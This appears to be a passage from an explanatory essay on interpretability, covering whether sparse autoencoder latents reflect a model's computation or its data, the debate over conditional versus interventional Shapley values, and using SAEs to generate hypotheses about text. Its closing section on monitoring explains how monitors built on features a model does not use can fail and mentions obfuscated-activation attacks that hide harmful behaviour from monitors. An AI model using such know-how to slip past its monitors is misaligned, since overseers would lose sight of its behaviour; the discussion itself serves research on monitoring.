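*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, the theory predicted the arrangement of major and minor chords almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Four astronomy books were enough to place stars and other objects roughly by their positions in the sky, and the same pattern was clearer in the activations of several large language models.

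These results explain why activations reflect the data, but they don't show that the features of the activations are also features of the model. A word embedding model only stores vectors, so it has no later layers that could use a circle. If the circle appears there too, finding one in a language model is weak evidence about what the model computes. Evidence that the model uses the circle has to come from elsewhere. Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models use circular representations to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November, and Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with days of the week also suggests this.

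### Where the two kinds of feature separate

A network may leave out patterns that would help it predict. Shai and colleagues expected this for natural language, because its belief states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model would have to compress them, and nobody knows what it would discard.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied the compression in small transformers. Each token in their data combined the outputs of five independent sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the sources separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network put 95 percent of its variance in 11 dimensions, so it had evidently learned to track the sources separately.

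The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, the sources' belief states now depended on one another, and the ten-dimensional solution lost information that would improve predictions. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They used more dimensions only later, and when few tokens were replaced, they stayed near ten throughout training. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results in the main experiments, so a lack of space doesn't seem to be the only cause of the compression.

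An SAE is unlikely to learn a pattern that the network has discarded, because the pattern is no longer in the activations. Patterns that remain in the activations but that the network doesn't need are more of a problem, like the component that Braun and colleagues found in layer 10 of GPT2-small. The argument from prediction is therefore a reason to expect a large overlap between the two kinds of feature, but it doesn't show whether a particular latent belongs to both.

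### True to the model or true to the data

Before SAEs, researchers had a similar disagreement about how to divide credit for a prediction among a model's input variables. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the variables one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages each variable's changes over every possible order. To do this, researchers have to decide what the model would predict when only some variables are known.

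Conditional values, also called observational values, fill in the unknown variables based on the known ones. Interventional values draw the unknown variables from their usual distribution, as if they were unrelated to the known ones.

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ and ignores its other input, x₂. Both inputs are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained.

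| Known variables | Expected prediction, conditional | Expected prediction, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional values, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after x₂, for an average of 0.55. x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after x₁, for an average of 0.45. With interventional values, x₁ gets all the credit and x₂ gets none.

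Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that only the second answer is right. They distinguished a property of the world, such as a person's income, from the number typed into the program. Properties of the world may cause one another in complicated ways, but only the numbers typed in cause the program's output. To learn what a number does, one should change it and leave the others as they usually are, which is how interventional values are computed. They also pointed out that SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, was based on a theory that called for conditional values but approximated them with interventional ones, so other researchers who tried to improve the package were making it less correct.

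Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. (One of them, Scott Lundberg, had helped develop SHAP.) They compared the two kinds of value in two cases.

Chen and colleagues first studied a model that predicts whether people will default on loans. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change to get a different decision from this model. The researchers ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because changing a variable that the model ignores does not change its prediction.

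In the second case, the goal was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped in favour of a close correlate. This is useful to a biologist, who wants to find those genes and has no particular interest in the model.

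Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the Lasso with the elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated variables. Interventional values then worked about as well as conditional values had with the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

Interventional values have a drawback too, because they test the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example, they treat x₁ as unrelated to x₂, so when x₂ is 1, x₁ is below −1 in about 16 percent of the cases they average over, compared with fewer than 1 in 100,000 in real data. These unrealistic inputs do no harm when f = x₁, but a more complicated model might behave strangely on them, and the explanation would include that behaviour. Ablation and patching can cause the same problem inside a network.

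Conditional values can also help people check a model for bias. In a model that predicted deaths, Chen and colleagues found that conditional values gave some credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, because it was correlated with variables such as waist measurement. An auditor could use the same method to look for a deliberately excluded variable, such as race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both kinds of value on US census data and describes the choice between them as still controversial.

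An SAE latent for part of the curve y = sin x is much like x₂ in this example, since it carries information about the output but the network doesn't use it. The dispute over SAEs is harder to settle because researchers also have to find the variables. With Shapley values, both sides agree on the variables and differ only on how to share the credit. Chen and colleagues noted that the two kinds of Shapley value agree when the variables are independent, and suggested looking for independent factors behind the inputs. Dictionary learning is one attempt to find something similar, but SAE latents are often far from independent.

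### Using SAEs to study text

For some purposes, the data is the only target. Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines and knows how many people clicked on each. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find out what makes a headline popular in 2025, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes in three steps:

1. Convert each text into a vector with a language model, and use an SAE to turn this vector into a list of latent values.
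2. Use a statistical method such as the Lasso to select the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate each selected latent and texts that don't activate it at all, and ask it to describe the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that ask a question get more clicks". *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) reports that these hypotheses were better than those from selecting coordinates of the original vectors, asking a language model directly, or using older methods based on topics or short phrases.

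It does not matter here whether the language model that produced the vectors uses a latent. A latent for part of the curve y = sin x would be a mistake in an account of a network that adds x and y, but it could be a discovery for someone studying how x and y are related. The instability of SAEs also matters less. If another random seed would have produced different latents, the researcher may miss some hypotheses but can still test the ones they found on new headlines.

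That test is essential, because some latents in a large dictionary will correlate with clicks by chance. If 10,000 latents have no connection with clicks, about 500 will still pass a significance test at the 5 percent level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore tests the hypotheses it finds with statistical methods designed for large numbers of them. Confounding is another problem. For example, questions might seem to attract clicks only because they're common in headlines about a popular topic, such as sports. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* addresses this by controlling for variables that the researcher names, such as the topic. Even then, the result is a correlation, and only an experiment would show whether rewriting a headline as a question brings more readers.

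Researchers have used SAEs in similar ways to study text written by AI. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for readable signs that a language model wrote a text. These signs also made strong classifiers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of chat models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4, including how often they offer further help. These are facts about a model's behaviour, but one can learn them from its responses without knowing how it computes those responses.

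Peng and colleagues use results like these to argue that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. A researcher who already knows the concept needs only labelled examples to train a probe or calculate a difference between average activations. These simple methods often beat SAEs, as they did in Kendiukhov's astronomy experiments. But researchers can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so an SAE's list of candidates is much more valuable for finding new concepts.

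This distinction explains much of SAEs' mixed record, but researchers still need to check what a network uses. Peng and colleagues' other main example of success is work that explains how language models complete a task by finding concepts that are active during the task. Features of the data are enough for discovering unknown concepts in text, but to discover unknown steps in a computation, researchers also need evidence that the model's computation includes them.

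### Whether weights mean anything without data

A more general defence of studying activations is that we can't judge whether a network is safe from its weights alone. One critic of the Apollo researchers gave the example of a classifier that distinguishes A from B, whose safety depends on what A and B are. Suppose a network returns 1 when its first input is larger than its second. This might be harmless if the inputs are a room's temperature and a thermostat setting, and an output of 1 turns the heating off. With the same weights, the network could kill a patient if the inputs are the dose they have received and the safe limit, and an output of 1 keeps a drug pump running.

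As the critic says, an explanation of a network has to refer to data at some point, but that doesn't mean the data should determine how to divide the network into parts. Researchers can choose the parts by their role in the computation and then use data to find out what they stand for. In the pump, the mechanism is a comparison between two numbers, and only the labels "dose" and "limit" come from outside. VPD works roughly this way, since researchers label its pieces by looking at the text where they matter.

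The critic also raised the harder problem of detecting what a model should have learned but didn't. If a medical model ignores a dangerous drug interaction, a complete list of the features it uses won't include that interaction. To notice the omission, someone would need a separate list of what matters in the data. Features of the data could help provide one, and this may be the best reason for wanting both kinds of feature. In the experiments with hidden Markov models, the researchers could calculate what an ideal predictor would track and then look for it in the network. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, and the critic doubted that anyone could list everything a model ought to respond to.

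### Readable concepts and monitoring

One critic valued readability more than an exact match with the network. This critic would have been satisfied with a full list of the concepts a model represents, even with some artefacts mixed in, but doubted that SAEs provide one. A company could use such a list to monitor a model, for example by raising an alarm when a latent for malware becomes active.

The Apollo researchers replied that even for monitoring, features without a clean causal role in the model can be misleading. In the example with f = x₁, x₂ predicts 81 percent of the variance in the output, so a monitor on x₂ would do well in tests on ordinary data. If x₁ and x₂ then stopped being correlated, perhaps because the model was being used in a new setting, x₂ would no longer predict the output, but a monitor on x₁ would still work.

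Someone might also break the correlation deliberately. One reader connected the researchers' argument with work on obfuscated activations, in which an attacker changes a model's internal activity so that monitors miss harmful behaviour. A monitor that relies on a feature the model doesn't use should be especially easy to evade, because changing that feature needn't affect the behaviour.

How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. A feature of the data may be enough to recognise requests about malware, and the company can measure the monitor's errors on labelled requests. But detecting that a model is about to write malware requires a feature involved in producing that behaviour, since the same topic also comes up when the model refuses or explains how to remove a virus. Even a causal feature isn't always enough, because the model may have another way to produce the same output.
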